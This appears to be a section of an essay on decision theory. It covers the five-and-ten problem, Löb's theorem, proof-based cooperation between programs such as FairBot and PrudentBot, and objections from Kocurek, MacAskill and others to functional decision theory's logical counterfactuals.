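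The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own options. Suppose the axioms proved that it would not take some act. They would then also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, so the procedure would return either that act or another that provably leads to the best outcome. It can't return the first act, because consistent axioms don't prove falsehoods about a finished computation. So either the procedure obtains the best outcome, or there is no act that the axioms prove it won't take.

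### Why an agent might take $5 instead of $10

A small change to the search makes an agent fail at a trivial choice. The *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, offers an agent a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. The agent knows the rules and its own source code. Here is one version of its program:

- Look for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", where x is larger than y.
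- If there is such a proof, take the $5. Otherwise take the $10.

This looks safe because the $10 bill is worth more. But let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The program then takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever the part after "if" is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
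5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

All five steps use only the source code and the rules, so the agent's axioms are enough to prove the conclusion in step 5. Establishing that S has a proof also requires a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

*Löb's theorem* concerns systems of axioms that can prove the usual facts about whole numbers and can reason about their own proofs. Löb showed that such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only if it can also prove the statement S itself. This may be surprising, because the first claim seems to mean only that the system's proofs can be trusted. The argument uses a statement, L, that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then S is true."

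1. Suppose that L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both L and the fact that L has a proof. Together these give a proof of S.
2. The system has already proved that if S has a proof, S is true. So if L has a proof, S is true.
3. That is exactly what L asserts, so the system has now proved L.
4. The system can confirm that L has a proof, and S follows.

By Löb's theorem, then, S does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

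The proof is valid, and S is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so in the logician's sense, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. But so are "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million." The agent's mistake is to treat the first statement as information about what taking the bill would bring, when it is true only because the agent won't take the bill.

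Soares and Fallenstein's procedure would take the $10, because it starts its search with the best outcome. If it had a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so its axioms would have proved something false. It can prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Both programs use the same axioms and the same meaning of "if", and only the order of the search keeps one of them from taking the $5. This makes the procedure hard to accept as an account of what would really follow from an act.

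### Programs that cooperate by proof

In 2014, Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues showed that Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if its opponent's code had an extra blank line. Their program FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

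Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both do, and S is true. This conditional is provable from the axioms and the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate. The programs could be written in different languages, because the proof concerns only what they do.

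As long as its axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. It gets 1 against a program that always defects, because it defects too, and 3 against a program that always cooperates, where defecting would have earned it 5. Altair criticised this as "waste". Barasz and colleagues address it with a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

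These programs cooperate without being identical and without supposing anything impossible, since each checks only what the other *will* do. A causal theorist can accept this, because entering a program in such a contest causes the opposing program to read it, so CDT recommends entering one that leads the other to cooperate. But the method applies to far fewer cases than FDT is meant to cover, because the players must be able to read each other's code and prove things about it.

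### Supposing something that could have happened

Schwarz asks why FDT needs impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem". That is possible even if she is not that kind of agent, since some agents are.

Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. If the number on somebody's lottery ticket is 7, the number on the ticket could have been even, although 7 could not have been. Likewise, "the agent's decision algorithm" could have returned a different answer, because the agent might have had a different algorithm, although no particular mathematical function could have returned anything else. Few people know which algorithm they use, so Kocurek thinks this reading suits most human choices. Only an agent who is certain which function she runs, and would stay certain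 whatever it returned, needs to suppose something impossible. This might be true of an artificial agent with access to its source code, or of a decision theorist who is completely committed to one theory.

Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that the easier reading still gives FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, the answer depends on how the twin was made. If somebody later copied the twin from the agent, the twin would have been the kind who cooperates if she had been. But if two factories installed the same program in two machines, one machine could have had a different program while the other kept its own, so supposing a difference in one is no reason to suppose it in the other. The agent would then defect, as she would under updateless CDT. FDT recommends cooperation in every version only if the agent supposes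 that the function itself returned something different.

For agents who do need impossible suppositions, Kocurek answers Schwarz's charge of incoherence. When an agent supposes that a contradiction is true, the agent uses the word "not" in a new way for the sake of argument. A theorist describing the agent can still use the word in the ordinary way, and in the theorist's terms the agent's probabilities obey the usual rules. On this account, people reason about impossible things by reinterpreting the words that describe them. But very many reinterpretations are possible, and Kocurek accepts that context determines which ones are reasonable. The account therefore makes it coherent to suppose that a function returned "both boxes", but it doesn't determine what happens to the Predictor's forecast under that supposition.

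### When do two machines run the same computation?

Even with a theory of logical counterfactuals, someone applying FDT would still need to know which physical events depend on which computations. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact of the matter. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that behaves identically except for the minus sign, so that it shows −5 where the ordinary one shows 5, and vice versa.

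If the foreign calculator's minus sign means what ours does, the machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But perhaps people in that country write negative numbers without the minus sign and positive numbers with it. In that case, the two machines run the same algorithm and display the answer in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how somebody chooses to read the displays. If so, whether a Predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice, and so does FDT's advice.

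The calculators are not the best example for his purpose, because FDT doesn't require the algorithms to be identical. On either reading, the foreign machine's display depends on the same sum. The same goes for the machine mentioned earlier that always does the opposite of the agent.

MacAskill's broader argument is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical process computes something only if its states can be matched to the steps of the computation. If enough ways of matching them are allowed, one process can count as running very many computations at once. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If the agent then supposed that her algorithm had returned a different answer, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different, and she might choose a box for that reason.

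A defender could insist that the match also hold for inputs the process never received. Someone can always make up a code after the event that turns last year's prices into the agent's reasoning. But the code would probably fail if the agent had faced a different problem, whereas a working copy of her would still give the right answer. This requirement rules out the most artificial matches, though it leaves open how closely a process has to match the agent's reasoning.

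*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) raises that question about a brother, an almost exact copy, and two successive versions of the same language model. If one version's algorithm had returned something else, would the other's have done so too? According to the essay, there is no way for this question to have an answer. Soares and Levinstein think that the output of a predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent should still vary with the agent's. They admit they have no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough, but think the right answer is clear in the cases they discuss. Their confidence is reasonable for an exact copy, but much less so for a brother.

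### Predictors that never model the agent

MacAskill also points out that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running anyone's algorithm. Scottish people might tend to take one box and English people both, and the Predictor might know only where the agent comes from. Or the Predictor might know how she behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these correlations like the gene in the gum case and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't depend on how the Predictor works.

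The example about nationality is weaker than it looks. Say that 60% of Scottish players and 40% of English players take one box, that half the players are Scottish, and that the Predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. For a player who somehow doesn't know her nationality, the values under EDT are

One-boxing: 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000

Two-boxing: 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000

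But a player who knows that she is Scottish also knows that the box is full, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT and FDT do. FDT disagrees with EDT only if the correlation remains after the agent accounts for everything she knows about herself, as it might with a hidden gene. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing when the Predictor uses such methods.

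The case is harder when the Predictor relies on past behaviour, because the agent may have used the same decision function in the past. If she supposes that the function returns "both" today, she must decide whether to suppose also that it returned "both" last year, in a similar problem that the Predictor observed. This is Schwarz's question about how far a supposition extends, and FDT's advice depends on the answer.

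MacAskill also worries that a tiny change in the Predictor's method could reverse FDT's advice. He begins with a physical condition that makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque one. In this case, FDT recommends two-boxing. He then adds someone who examines the condition and puts the money in, and assumes that FDT's supporters would now switch to one-boxing. They needn't switch, because the money still depends on the condition and not on what the agent's function returns, just as it does when a Predictor tests for a gene. But MacAskill also imagines the condition gradually becoming more complicated until it amounts to a Predictor who models the agent, and FDT's advice must change at some point in that process.

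How serious this is depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the difference that the agent's output makes to the probability of a full box. Then

Advantage of one-boxing = $1,000,000 × d − $1,000

| How much the output affects the chance of a full box (d) | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $0 |
| 10 percentage points | $99,000 |
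| 100 percentage points | $999,000 |

If d rises smoothly as the condition grows more like a model of the agent, the advice changes at the point where the two options are equally good, and a tiny change in the condition changes their values only slightly. EDT's advice changes in the same harmless way when the Predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But if the condition either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, one small alteration can move the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000. A graded account of similarity would therefore answer MacAskill's objection, but nobody has yet supplied one.

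### Do the other theories have the same problem?

Defenders of FDT often reply that every decision theory requires considering acts that don't happen. In Topper's general version of the point, a good decision procedure is a deterministic function, so if it returns b in some situation, it could not have returned c. Yet comparing b with c requires working out what would follow from c. The theories differ in how much else they change in that hypothetical case.

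Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT is less precise than it looks. It requires a causal diagram with a single node for the agent's act, but an accurate description of a machine would have a huge number of transistors and no such node. The act is harder to identify if the agent is spread over several computers. A diagram that leaves out the transistors may also leave out things that matter, such as the chance that an option requiring a lot of computation will overheat the machine. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, says that EDT also has trouble when agents are computer programs that can prove too much about what they will do.

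The reply is fair, but the problem is still easier for causal decision theory than for FDT. A causal theorist who imagines her hand reaching for the other box may be imagining something the laws of physics ruled out, but she can still describe a consistent world in which it happens, such as one where a nerve misfires. Her supposition contradicts no mathematics, so the principle of explosion doesn't apply. FDT excludes this way of imagining the act, because a misfiring nerve would leave the Predictor's forecast and the twin's choice unchanged.

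Demski also thinks the gap matters less than critics suggest. He describes FDT as an umbrella term that is partly vague by design, and UDT as the clearer theory. For a single agent who is uncertain only about ordinary facts, UDT needs no logical counterfactuals. That covers much of the dispute over Bomb, but not problems with several agents or logical uncertainty, such as the one with a twin who runs the same code independently.

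### How an agent could find out

MacDermott and colleagues raise a different difficulty, about evidence. An agent who follows EDT can learn the probabilities she needs by recording what similar agents do in the same situation and what they get. An agent who follows CDT needs an experiment in which she assigns each of these agents an act at random and compares the results. The assignment must come from outside the situation, so that no Predictor could have foreseen it. For updateless CDT, she would assign decision rules instead of acts.

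An agent using FDT needs to know what would happen if a function returned a different output everywhere at once. No experimenter can make a function do that. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover the facts that FDT requires, and that an explanation would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. This is one of their reasons for suggesting updateless EDT as a substitute.

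In simple cases, an experimenter could come close to testing what would happen if an agent's program cooperated wherever it runs. She could install a cooperating program in the agent and in every copy, and see how they all fare. But she would first have to decide which machines count as copies, and whether to include the approximate ones and the brother, and she can't learn that from the experiment.
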